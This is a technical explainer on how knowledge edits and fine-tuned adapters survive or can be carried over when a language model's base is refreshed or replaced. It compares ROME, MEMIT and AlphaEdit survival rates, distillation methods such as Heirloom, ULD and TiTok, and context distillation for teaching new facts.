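In a two-dimensional example, let Sweden's old key be (1, 0) and the correction be (2, −1), so the added matrix has rows (2, 0) and (−1, 0). This matrix adds (1.2, −0.6) to the output for Sweden's new key, (0.6, 0.8), and (1.8, −0.9) to the output for Switzerland's, (0.9, 0.44).

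The edit can fail even if the keys match perfectly, because the correction is the gap between the value the old model's later layers needed and the value the old W produced, and a refresh changes both. Using the covariance C doesn't solve this either. The share of the correction that q receives becomes kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k, which still depends on the old key k and on statistics from the old model.

### How many edits survive fine-tuning?

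The cosines in this example are invented, and how far a real update moves the keys has to be measured. Two studies give indirect evidence by editing a model, fine-tuning it on something unrelated, and counting the edits that still work.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. They chose 50 facts that each model answered confidently and replaced the answers with false ones from the CounterFact dataset, such as that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5. They compared ROME and MEMIT with ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer and with MALMEN, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. As a control, they tracked 100 unedited facts. They also removed fine-tuning text that shared keywords with the edited facts, so the training wouldn't contradict the edits.

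After instruction tuning on Llama 3 8B, 37.4 per cent of the ROME edits survived, compared with 63.4 per cent for single-layer fine-tuning and 81.5 per cent for MALMEN. With only 50 facts, the ROME figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, but this is much smaller than the gap between ROME and the control facts, about 82 per cent of which the model still answered correctly. Editing caused most of the losses among the control facts, before any instruction tuning.

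On GPT-2 XL, how well edits survived also depended on the type of training. ROME and MEMIT edits survived worst after training on web text, film-review classification or instructions. ROME edits survived best of all after training on other facts in the CounterFact format. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties the edit to that format.

When an edit failed, the original answer rarely came back. ROME raised the probability of "Apple" in the Windows Mobile example to 99.2 per cent. After two training passes over the web text, the most likely answer was "Intel", followed by "Nokia" and "Google". The original answer, "Microsoft", was not in the top three. A developer who checks only whether the old wrong answer has returned would miss many failed edits.

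*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study covering 254 combinations of model, editing method, dataset, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The editing methods included MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which restricts each change to the null space of the layer's existing knowledge. The keys of existing facts barely use the directions in this space, so changes there should leave those facts intact. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 edits from zsRE, a set of real-world questions and answers, that worked before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions.

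| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Because zsRE uses true facts, a model gets some of them right without any edit. Meng and colleagues measured 22.2 per cent for unedited GPT-2 XL, so the 24.7 per cent in the second row suggests that full fine-tuning removed nearly all the benefit of those edits.

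Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning damages edits more than LoRA does. In their zsRE experiments, full fine-tuning reduced the edit success rate by a relative 38 per cent on average, compared with about 30 per cent for LoRA. But that average depends heavily on Llama 2, where full fine-tuning reduced success by 74 per cent. On GPT-J, full fine-tuning reduced it by less than 5 per cent and LoRA did more harm, so a developer can't assume that LoRA will preserve edits better.

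### AlphaEdit and edits that start working late

AlphaEdit usually loses more than MEMIT. With 100 edits on Llama 2, MEMIT lost 9.7 points after LoRA training and AlphaEdit lost 35.4, but AlphaEdit began far ahead and still finished slightly ahead. On GPT-J, the two methods were nearly equal.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is fragile because the fine-tuning loss doesn't account for the null space, so training can overwrite the edits stored there. This explanation is probably incomplete, because in plain gradient descent the update to a weight matrix is a combination of the inputs it receives, so training would barely alter directions that those inputs don't use. Practical optimisers and LoRA's random starting matrix can still disturb those directions. Edits may also fail because training changes the earlier layers, so that the subject's key no longer matches the edit.

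One of their experiments supports this second explanation. They made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits and then fine-tuned only the layers that the edits hadn't touched. The edited matrices stayed the same, but the success rate fell from 100 to 60.3 per cent. This is the closest result to the misfire example, because only the network around the edits changed.

They also report that training every layer erased fewer edits than this. That comparison is doubtful, because the success rates they give for training every layer of Llama 2, 98.00 and 90.55 per cent, are identical to their main results for GPT-2 XL. Their main results for Llama 2 are 66 per cent or lower.

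Wen and Zhang protected ROME edits by freezing layers. They edited layer 1 of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, then trained only the layers after layer 40. The edited facts survived as well as the control facts did. This fits the same explanation, since freezing the early layers keeps both the key and the edited matrix fixed. The method only helps someone who controls the training, so it can't help a customer waiting for a provider's next release.

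Some edits began to work only after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues edited a model to give English as the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, but it answered "United States" until it was fine-tuned on unrelated questions, after which it answered "English". They attribute this to conflicts within a large batch of edits, where one edit raises the probability of a word and another lowers it. If fine-tuning erases the second edit, the first can take effect. Edits that start working late can offset failed ones in the overall success rate, so a developer needs to check each edit individually.

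### What this implies for an upgrade

In these experiments, editing comes before further training. A developer copying an edit to a refreshed base applies it after training, because the provider has already trained the unedited model. If θ is the old base's weights, E the change from the edit and U the change from further training, both orders give θ + E + U, provided that U is roughly the same with or without the edit. That is plausible for a small edit. Cheng and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with and without prior edits had largely overlapping internal activations.

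The survival rates are therefore only a rough guide to how well an edit would copy to a refreshed model, and they are probably optimistic. A provider's update usually involves much more training than these experiments did, and its data may contradict the edit. Training on knowledge-rich data also seems to damage edits more than training on other data. For 100 MEMIT edits on GPT-J, success was 75.6 per cent after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 89.9 per cent after fine-tuning on commonsense questions. The models tested are also old and small, with at most eight billion parameters.

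The results don't establish what happens when a new generation of base model replaces the old one, because every experiment keeps the same architecture and starts most of the weights from their old values. Even if the new base has a matrix of the right shape for E, its keys may be unrelated to the old ones.

### Repeating the edit from its request

A developer who saved the edit request can reuse it on the new base, but almost everything else needs recomputing:

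| Ingredient | What to do on the new base |
|---|---|
| Subject, prompt and new answer | Reuse, after checking that the answer is still true |
| Layers to edit | Test again, especially after a generation change |
| Key covariance C | Estimate again for each edited layer |
| Weight λ and other settings | Tune again on a sample of edits |
| Key k and value v | Compute again for every fact |

MEMIT also has to recompute the keys and the remaining correction after it changes each layer, because each change alters the inputs of later layers (*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026).

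The settings differ between models. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used layers 3 to 8 and λ = 15,000 for GPT-J, but layers 5 to 10 and λ = 4,000 for LLaMA. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, used the default layer in the EasyEdit toolkit instead of running causal tracing. Tracing may not find the best layer, since *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports differences between where tracing locates a fact and where editing works. Trying several layers on a few dozen edits is a more direct way to find which works best.

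Repeating an edit on a new architecture takes more work. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, and the researchers had to pick a new set of matrices and measure editing success on each. Repeating an edit can also fail. Cheng and colleagues tried three choices of layers on a DeepSeek model, with poor results each time. With the layers that causal tracing selected, the success rate was 20.2 per cent for 1,000 edits and 0.4 per cent for 10,000.

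When the method does work, each edit is fast. In *Joint Knowledge Editing*, 10,000 MEMIT edits took about 9 hours on GPT-J and 3.6 hours on LLaMA at lower numerical precision, or roughly one to three seconds each. Estimating the covariance adds substantial computation, but the developer does it only once per base model and can reuse the result for every edit.

Repeating a log of short factual corrections on the new model is likely to take less work than distillation because it doesn't require a full training run. The advantage shrinks if the developer has only a handful of edits and must first find settings for an unfamiliar architecture. Distillation may also be the better choice when the new model has to reproduce an edit's implications as well as the stated fact.

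### Keeping the edits outside the base model

A developer can avoid repeating edits by storing them in a separate model. *One for All* (2025) introduces OnceEdit, which fine-tunes a small model on the new facts and combines its output probabilities with those of a large one. For each input, the small model also produces a weight α between 0 and 1, which is high when the question concerns an edited fact:

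combined output = α · (small model's output) + (1 − α) · (large model's output)

Since the two models may use different tokenizers, OnceEdit first translates both outputs into a shared form based on the tokens the models have in common. Moving to a new large model requires only a new translation matrix, which takes about as much computation to build as generating 600 to 1,000 tokens.

With 200 zsRE edits, OnceEdit produced the new answer 90 to 93 per cent of the time on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5 7B. Locality was much worse on CounterFact, at 16 to 25 per cent for the same three models, which means that many answers changed when they should have stayed the same. The developer also has to run the second model alongside the first for as long as the edits are needed.

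### When the request is lost or out of date

A developer who kept only the edited weights can't simply repeat the edit on a new model. If the unedited old base still exists, subtracting its weights from the edited ones isolates the change. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of a ROME edit can reveal which layer was changed, and that the edited weights can help identify which relation was edited, such as a person's native language.

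In principle, a developer should also be able to find the subject. The edit's row vector is proportional to (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, so a developer who recomputes C on the old base can recover the direction of k and compare it with the keys of likely subjects. This would be much harder for a MEMIT update that mixes thousands of facts. If nobody can reconstruct the request, the developer has to query the old patched model instead.

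A saved request can also become outdated. Suppose a developer edited the old base in 2023 to name a company's new chief executive, who left in 2025. A new base pretrained on later text may name the successor, and repeating the edit would replace a correct answer with an outdated one. If the new base gives neither the requested answer nor the one the edit replaced, the developer needs to check a current source before deciding whether to repeat the edit. Storing a date and a source with each request makes that check quicker.

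## How does distillation carry a patch's behaviour to a new base model?

A developer can distil a patch that is too large to restate as a short request, provided the old patched model still runs. The developer prompts the old model, records its answers, and trains the new base model to reproduce them.

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, made an early case for doing this. They observed that people usually throw away their old adapters and fine-tunes when a new base arrives, and they proposed using the old patched model as a teacher instead. To simulate upgrades, they continued pretraining RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on four kinds of text in turn, from biomedical papers to news, and treated each result as a new release. Their training loss was

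loss = β · (task loss) + (1 − β) · [ KL(T ‖ S) + α · Σ ‖h_T − h_S‖² ]

T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to the task's labels. The vectors h_T and h_S are the outputs of matching layers in the two models, and the sum runs over all layers. The task loss requires labelled examples, and β sets its weight.

In one test, the old patched model had trained on a complete dataset, while the new model had only a small labelled sample. Adding distillation raised the new model's score from 58.0 to 71.3 on classifying relations between chemicals and proteins, from 78.3 to 84.3 on film reviews, and from 48.2 to 66.7 on classifying citations in research papers. The labelled sample was the same with and without distillation, so the gain came from the old patched model. When Qin and colleagues removed the task loss and used only unlabelled Wikipedia text as prompts, the new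 model still scored 89.4 on the film reviews.

All of these upgrades are refreshes, so the last term of the loss can pair each layer of the teacher with the same layer of the student. A developer moving to a base with a different number of layers would have to drop the term or work out a new pairing. The methods below compare only the outputs of the teacher and student.

### The procedure

1. Collect prompts from within the patch's scope.
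2. Run the old patched model on each prompt and store its output.
3. Freeze the new base, attach a new adapter, and train the adapter until the new model's outputs match the stored ones.
4. Stop when agreement with the old patched model on held-out prompts no longer improves.

Because the outputs are on disk by the end of step 2, the two models never have to be in memory together.

Deciding when to stop is harder than in ordinary training, where the developer would check accuracy on labelled examples. Agreement on the training prompts isn't a useful guide, because it tends to keep rising as long as training continues. Heirloom, Chen and colleagues' system for moving personal adapters on phones, holds back a fifth of the prompts and trains on the rest. It measures the KL divergence on the held-out prompts after 2, 4, 8 and 16 passes through the data, then trains a fresh adapter on all the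 prompts for the number of passes that gave the lowest divergence.

The same check can be used to choose the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In a test with rank-32 adapters, the learning rate that suited the old adapter gave 50.3 per cent accuracy on the new base, while the one chosen using held-out divergence gave 55.9 per cent.

### Keeping the probabilities or only the top label

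When a task has a fixed set of answers, the old patched model's output for a prompt can be one probability per answer. Suppose it tags a film as comedy with probability 0.6, thriller with 0.3 and romance with 0.1, and the unpatched new base gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The divergence is

KL(T ‖ S) = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.659 + 0 − 0.161 ≈ 0.50 nats

(A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give.) The model converts a raw score for each label into a probability. The gradient of the divergence with respect to each score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is −0.4 for comedy, 0 for thriller and +0.4 for romance. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the score for comedy, lowers the one for romance, and leaves the one for thriller unchanged because the student's probability already matches the teacher's.

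Suppose the developer stored only the top label, comedy. The target becomes 1, 0 and 0, and the gradient becomes −0.8, +0.3 and +0.5. Training pushes thriller down as well, although its probability of 0.3 was correct. A student that ends at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 picks the right tag, but its divergence from the teacher is still about 0.36. The top label also omits the teacher's confidence, so a film that the teacher tags as comedy with probability 0.97 produces the same target.

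Chen and colleagues found that matching the full label probabilities gave accuracy 1.8 to 3.3 points higher on movie tagging than matching only the top label.

Label probabilities also avoid most of the problems caused by differences between tokenizers. For each model, Heirloom takes the score for the first token of every label at the position where the answer begins, then rescales those scores into probabilities that sum to one. Each model uses its own tokenizer, and only the labels are compared, so the rest of the vocabulary doesn't affect the comparison.

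This requires the labels to begin with different tokens, which they don't always do. Phi-3.5's tokenizer puts a separate space token before a digit, so labels that are ratings from one to five all begin with the same token, and a comparison at that position provides no information. Chen and colleagues therefore use the first position where the labels differ.

### Matching next-token distributions across tokenizers

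Tasks such as writing a customer email or a headline have no fixed set of answers. After a refresh, the developer can match the two models' probability distributions over the whole vocabulary at every position in a text, which is the most detailed target available. For Qwen3, this is about 152,000 probabilities per position. After a generation change, the two models' vocabularies no longer match, so the KL divergence between their distributions is undefined.

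Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation*, get around this with universal logit distillation, or ULD. At each position, ULD sorts both lists of probabilities from largest to smallest, pads the shorter list with zeros, and adds up the absolute differences. The training loss combines this distance with the ordinary loss for predicting the teacher's text:

loss = Σ over positions [ −log S(next token) + λ · Σ |sorted S − sorted T| ]

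Sorting the probabilities removes the need to match tokens between the two models, but it also discards which token each probability belongs to. In the film example, the sorted lists are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, so the distance is 0.2. A student that gave comedy 0.1, thriller 0.3 and romance 0.6 would have a distance of zero, even though it had swapped the teacher's probabilities for comedy and romance. The student therefore learns how confident to be from ULD's second term, but it can learn which token to favour only from the text loss.

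Boizard and colleagues distilled two seven-billion-parameter models into three much smaller ones from other families and compared ULD with training on the teacher's text alone. Averaged over the six teacher-student pairs, ULD raised the score from 72.0 to 74.3 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and from 26.1 to 27.1 on summarising dialogues. The gains were fairly consistent, though one pair did slightly worse on two of the five tasks. ULD with half the training data beat text-only training with all of it.

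These experiments compress a large model into a small one, so they aren't direct evidence about upgrades. Chen and colleagues did test ULD on two upgrades, adding it to text distillation for a headline-writing task. The score changed by +0.25 on one and −0.05 on the other, both well within the margin of error. They stored only the largest 256 or 1,024 probabilities at each position, which made the method slightly weaker.

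ULD also pairs tokens by position, so it compares the fifth token of one version with the fifth token of the other. If only one tokenizer splits a word in two, every later pair is off by one. *Multi-Level Optimal Transport for Universal Cross-Tokenizer Knowledge Distillation on Language Models* (2024) aims to improve on this by ranking vocabulary entries once for a whole sequence instead of separately at each token, and by comparing only the most influential entries.

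Another approach matches tokens by spelling. Minimum-edit-distance alignment pairs near matches such as "gets" and "get", and moves the teacher's probability to the most similar string in the student's vocabulary. Unlike sorting, this keeps track of which word the probability belongs to, but it can pair unrelated tokens when similar spellings have different meanings.

### Using the teacher's text

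For open-ended tasks, the simplest training target is the text of the old patched model's answers. The new model learns to predict that text using its own tokenizer, so the method works for any pair of tokenizers. A developer can use it even when the old model is available only through a service that returns text. *TuneShift-KD*, by Guan, Ohene-Agyei and colleagues (2026), uses this target to transfer fine-tuned skills between model families. The drawback, as with top labels, is that each stored answer records only one choice at each position.

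Most of the words in an answer also have little to do with the patch. Jung and Kim (2025), in *TITOK*, score each token by how much the old adapter contributed to it:

excess = log P(token | old base with adapter) − log P(token | old base alone)

If the adapter raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the excess is about 1.39, while a rise from 0.94 to 0.95 gives an excess of about 0.01. TiTok trains the new adapter only on the highest-scoring tokens. When the tokenizers differ, it matches old and new tokens by the text they cover and carries the selection across. If one old token becomes three new ones, all three get its mark. If three become one, the new token gets the average of their marks.

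Jung and Kim report an average improvement of 8.5 per cent over ordinary distillation, across settings that included moving an adapter from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary distillation used different synthetic prompts, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of selecting tokens.

### Training on text the student writes

A student trained on the teacher's text learns to predict each token from the teacher's preceding words, but in use it has to continue its own. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) calls this a train–inference mismatch. If the student departs early from the teacher's wording, it can end up continuing a text unlike anything in its training data, and *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that such errors compound.

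On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher score it. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training language models, gives the usual recipe. For each token the student chose, the system computes

signal = log T(token) − log S(token)

and training makes the token more likely if the signal is positive and less likely if it is negative. The teacher doesn't have to write anything. As *B-OPSD* (2026) explains, one pass over the student's text yields the teacher's distribution at every position.

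In the film example, a student that writes "romance" gets a signal of ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, and one that writes "comedy" gets ln(0.6/0.2), or +1.10. "Thriller" gets zero. The student writes these tags with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so the average signal is about −0.585. This is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, KL(S ‖ T), in which the two models are swapped.

Scoring only the token that the student wrote takes little compute and gives an estimate that is correct on average but noisy. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the most common version, and also covers one that uses more compute to compare the two models on the student's k most likely tokens. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026), which distills across model families, follows the company Thinking Machines Lab in using the single-token version.

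Switching to reverse KL can matter for a patch because it penalizes the student less for dropping the teacher's less likely answers. If the student becomes overconfident and gives comedy 0.98 and the other tags 0.01 each, the reverse KL is about 0.42, while the ordinary KL(T ‖ S) is about 0.96. The lower penalty may be fine for a patch that teaches one correct format, but it is a poor fit for a personal adapter that is valuable partly for how it balances several plausible answers. On-policy training doesn't require reverse KL, and *B-OPSD* gives the ordinary KL and a mixture of the two as alternatives.

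The method also takes more compute, because the student has to keep generating new text as it changes and the teacher, the old patched model, has to keep running to score that text. *Miles v0.1* can put the teacher on a separate server, but this isn't an option on a phone. The teacher's scores may be less useful when the student's text is poor, so *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) adds training on selected answers that the teacher wrote.

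On-policy training helps little when the answer is one short label, because the student writes almost nothing before the token that matters. It is more promising for long answers. However, the teacher in on-policy training is usually stronger than the student, whereas an old patched model may be stronger than the new base model only within the patch's scope. There seems to be little evidence that on-policy training helps in that situation.

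### Heirloom's test on three generation changes

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of distillation across upgrades. They used the movie-tagging task from LaMP, a public benchmark of individual users' histories. The model has to predict which of 15 tags a particular user would give a film. The test covered 19 users with 92 to 251 films each.

For every base model, the researchers trained a general tagging adapter on public examples, as a stand-in for one a phone maker might supply. They trained it further on each user's own films and tags to produce that user's old personal adapter. On the new base, distillation started from that base's general adapter and used at most 128 of the user's film descriptions, without their tags. They split each user's films into four parts and tested on each part in turn.

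The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the old patched model, which scored 54.3, 58.9 and 57.0 per cent before the three upgrades. The numbers in brackets are negative flips, as a percentage of the answers the old patched model got right.

| Method on the new base | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
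| General adapter only | −15.4 (47) | −12.1 (38) | −13.7 (38) |
| General adapter, with eight similar labelled films in the prompt | −15.0 (46) | −9.1 (32) | −6.2 (27) |
| Distillation, full label probabilities | +1.9 (14) | +0.6 (15) | −0.3 (13) |
| Distillation, top label only | −1.1 (21) | −2.7 (22) | −2.0 (18) |
| Distillation from a teacher without the personal adapter | −10.6 (37) | −15.0 (40) | −14.1 (37) |
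| Retraining with the user's labels | +2.4 (21) | +2.3 (15) | +0.1 (17) |

Distillation kept the old accuracy on all three upgrades without using any stored tags. The +1.9 on one upgrade falls just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is not firm evidence of an improvement. With 19 users, the 95 per cent intervals for the other two upgrades extend about two points either side of the average.

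The control used a non-personal teacher but kept the same film descriptions and training procedure. Its accuracy ended 10.6 to 15.0 points below the old patched model, so the benefit came from the teacher rather than from the prompts or the extra training.

The phrase "without labels" needs some qualification. The old personal adapter had trained on these film descriptions, and the old patched model's top answers on them mostly reproduced the user's own tags, so distillation was recovering many of the labels from the adapter's weights. This is useful to someone who has deleted the labels, but it also means that deleting them doesn't remove the information from the phone. Recovered labels can't explain the whole result, though, because distillation with prompts from public data ended only 0.5 to 1.9 points below the old patched model.

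Retraining on labelled data was slightly more accurate on average than distillation, but it depended on careful tuning. The researchers used labelled validation data to choose its learning rate and number of passes. When they reused the settings from the old personal adapter, retraining ended 2.3 to 5.1 points below the old patched model. Distillation kept the old learning rate and needed only a choice of training length, and a fixed eight passes did about as well as choosing the length with held-out data.

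Distillation also caused fewer negative flips than retraining on two of the three upgrades and the same number on the third. Retraining fixed more of the old model's errors, which distillation tends to copy.

### Reusing the weights instead

The same study tested weight reuse on the same users. When the base model changed from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the old personal adapter loaded normally but lost 7.2 points. It did worse for 18 of the 19 users and got 23 per cent of previously correct answers wrong (negative flips). Distillation lost 0.8 points, with 13 per cent negative flips, and retraining lost 0.5 points.

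Chen and colleagues also tried starting distillation from the copied adapter, but it scored 5.1 points lower than starting from the new general adapter. Qin and colleagues, however, had found that starting from the old weights usually improved distillation. The two results may not conflict, because Qin and colleagues compared the old weights with a random start, while Chen and colleagues compared them with an adapter that already fitted the task and the new base. The Qwen refresh also changed how the model encodes word positions, which probably made the old weights a worse match.

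In the Phi upgrade, only some of the matrices still had the right shape. Copying those onto the bare new base changed 107 of 2,555 answers and raised accuracy by 0.3 points.

LoRASuite, which translates an adapter's matrices between models of different shapes, did far worse. The translated adapter scored 8.9 per cent, while the new base model scored 26.3 per cent with no adapter. Further training on up to 100 labelled films raised the translated adapter's score only to 26.2 per cent, whereas the same training starting from the general adapter reached 57.7 per cent.

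This is weaker evidence against translating weights than it looks. LoRASuite's released code doesn't support the Phi models, so Chen and colleagues wrote their own version from the published equations. Those equations multiply by transposed weight matrices where an exact conversion would need inverses, and for this pair of models the equations enlarged the first layer's attention update about 610 times. Even translating an adapter from Phi-3.5 to Phi-3.5 lowered one user's score by 25.8 points. When the researchers used a form of inverse instead, the same translation left the adapter almost unchanged. They don't report how the corrected version performs on the actual upgrade, so a better translation might still work.

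### Longer histories and open-ended writing

The limit of 128 stored inputs barely mattered for movie tagging, since it covered the whole training history of 16 of the 19 users. It mattered more in a second task, predicting the star rating a user would give a product from the text of their review. Each of the 100 users had 450 training reviews, so the limit discarded 72 per cent of them. These are the results for the upgrade from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B:

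| | All 450 reviews | 128 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with labels | 75.1 | 73.8 |
| Distillation without labels | 74.5 | 72.9 |

The old patched model scored 73.8. Doing without the ratings lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points, and discarding most of the reviews lowered it by 1.3 to 1.6. A developer who wants to keep less personal data would therefore lose less accuracy by deleting the ratings than by deleting most of the reviews. With the limit in place, 67 of the 100 users had a less accurate model after the upgrade than before it.

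Retraining on labelled data clearly scored best on the third task, writing headlines in a user's style. Chen and colleagues tested ten users and scored each headline by ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording it shares, in the same order, with the user's own headline. On the two Qwen upgrades, the old patched models scored 12.66 and 13.41, distillation from up to 512 stored articles scored 12.31 and 13.63, and retraining scored 13.11 and 14.62. Retraining scored higher than distillation for nine of the ten users on each upgrade.

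Part of that lead may have come from more data, because retraining used each user's full history of up to 1,000 articles. Better settings also helped. With the old adapter's settings, retraining scored 12.15 and 13.37, slightly below distillation. Those settings had weakened the old patched model, and a student trained to copy its headlines has no way to learn to write better ones.

All three tasks have short answers that a program can score, so the results provide no evidence about long conversations, tool use or refusals. They also provide little evidence about preferences that change over time, because the data contain no usable dates for the films and the researchers split each user's history at random instead of training on earlier choices and testing on later ones.

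### What it costs on a phone

Heirloom works in two stages because the phone can't hold the old model in memory while training the new one. On a OnePlus 15 with 16 gigabytes of memory, only 2.2 gigabytes remained free while the new 4B model was training, and the old base needed 3.9. The stored label probabilities take up 30 bytes per film. If training is interrupted, the phone can restart that stage without loading the old model again.

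For the median user, who had 83 stored films, distilling the adapter to Qwen3.5-4B with eight passes took 38 minutes and used 20 per cent of the battery. Labelled retraining took about 10 minutes and 5 per cent, mainly because it worked best with two passes on this upgrade. Using held-out prompts to choose the training length raised distillation's time to 71 minutes.

A user with no stored films needs far more prompts. With 512 public prompts and four passes, the estimate rose to about two hours and 60 per cent of the battery. Adding the held-out check raised the total to nearly 15 hours and four full charges, too long for one night on the charger.

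## Which prompts should the old model answer?

Distillation compares the old and new models only on the prompts the developer supplies. For prompts x₁ to x_N, the loss is

loss = (1/N) · Σ KL( T(·|xᵢ) ‖ S(·|xᵢ) )

This loss can reach zero while the new model still answers other prompts wrongly. Suppose an adapter makes a support assistant add a safety warning whenever a customer mentions a recalled battery. If none of the training prompts mention the battery, a new model that never gives the warning has the same loss as one that always does. The new model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises from the training prompts.

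### A prompt set for one edited fact

For a narrow edit, the developer knows the scope and can write the prompts by hand. A small set for the edit that made Sweden a NATO member might look like this:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Is Sweden a member of NATO? | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Has Sweden joined the North Atlantic alliance? | Yes |
| Implication | Does NATO's mutual-defence clause cover an attack on Sweden? | Yes |
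| Implication | Which Nordic countries are outside NATO? | None |
| Near miss, other country | Is Austria a member of NATO? | No |
| Near miss, other fact | Does Sweden use the euro? | No |
| Near miss, other date | Was Sweden a member of NATO in 2010? | No |

Without the near misses, a student could reach a low loss by answering yes to almost any question about NATO membership. The question about 2010 also stops it from answering as if Sweden had always been a member.

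The developer should keep some prompts back for testing, preferably whole implications rather than random prompts. A held-out paraphrase is almost a copy of a training prompt, so the student will probably pass it even if it has learned little.

For near-miss prompts, the new base model's answers are usually safer targets than the old patched model's, once the developer has checked them, because the edit may have damaged the old model's answers to those prompts. The old model may also repeat the new fact without drawing its implications, and a student that copies it will also fail to draw them.

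### Teaching a fact with a model that has it in its prompt

Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, addressed the problem of implications by putting the fact in the teacher's prompt. Language models can often draw inferences from a sentence in the prompt that they fail to draw after training on the same sentence. The teacher and student start as copies of one model, and only the teacher sees the sentence. Researchers call this setup context distillation.

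For each new subject, they took the first sentence of its Wikipedia article as the definition. A language model wrote five continuations of that sentence, and the student trained on these with the loss

loss = average, over the tokens after the subject's name, of KL( T(·|definition, earlier tokens) ‖ S(·|earlier tokens) )

Suppose the definition describes ChatGPT as a chatbot and a continuation reads "ChatGPT can respond to natural language questions". The definition makes "respond" more likely, so the teacher's and student's predictions differ there, and the student is trained to reduce the difference. Where the definition doesn't change the prediction, the divergence and the update are both zero. The loss skips the tokens before the name because the text up to that point doesn't identify the subject, and training on those tokens could change the student's answers on other subjects.

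The method was tested by measuring how well each model predicted a missing phrase in Wikipedia sentences about subjects that emerged in 2022. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so lower is better.

| Method | GPT-Neo 1.3B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 28.5 | 9.0 |
| Distillation, continuations by the model itself | 26.0 | 8.0 |
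| Distillation, continuations by GPT-3.5 | 25.3 | 7.8 |
| Definition left in the prompt | 21.9 | 7.2 |

Distillation with GPT-3.5's continuations achieved about 60 per cent of the improvement from leaving the definition in the prompt. The model's own continuations worked nearly as well, so the method doesn't depend on a stronger model. Perplexity on unrelated subjects stayed about the same or fell slightly.

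In an ablation on GPT-Neo, Padmanabhan and colleagues kept the right definition and varied the continuations. The proper continuations lowered perplexity from 31.0 to 25.3. Continuations written for other subjects lowered it to 28.9, or to 26.7 when they added the right subject's name to the front. Most of the benefit therefore came from text that mentioned the subject, even if the rest was irrelevant. With the proper continuations and the wrong definition, perplexity rose to 33.6.

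The method did less well on false facts from CounterFact. On 150 edits to GPT-2 XL, it scored 79.3 on the direct question and 68.0 on paraphrases, against 100 and 95.3 for ROME. On questions about neighbouring subjects, it scored 22.8 and ROME scored 13.8, both well below the unedited model's 53.7. All the training text concerned the edited subjects, so the loss didn't penalise changes to the neighbouring answers. Including near misses in the prompt set might have prevented some of this damage, but the experiment didn't do so.

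This approach is practical for upgrades because a developer who saved the edit request can put it in the new base's prompt and use the new base as its own teacher. The old model isn't needed, and the tokenizers match. The approach suits a log of facts better than a style or a skill, which may not fit in a prompt. Padmanabhan and colleagues tried batches of at most 150 subjects and tested only models below ten billion parameters.

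### Later work on context distillation

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) removes the need to generate continuations by splitting a real document at a sentence boundary. The teacher is given the earlier part, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions for the next sentence without that part. This works if the developer has documents about the new facts, and it avoids training on errors that a generator introduces.

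*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) combines context distillation with on-policy training. The contents of the teacher's prompt also affect accuracy. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports 89 per cent strict accuracy on new knowledge when the prompt held both an article and a worked answer, and 75 per cent when it held only the article.

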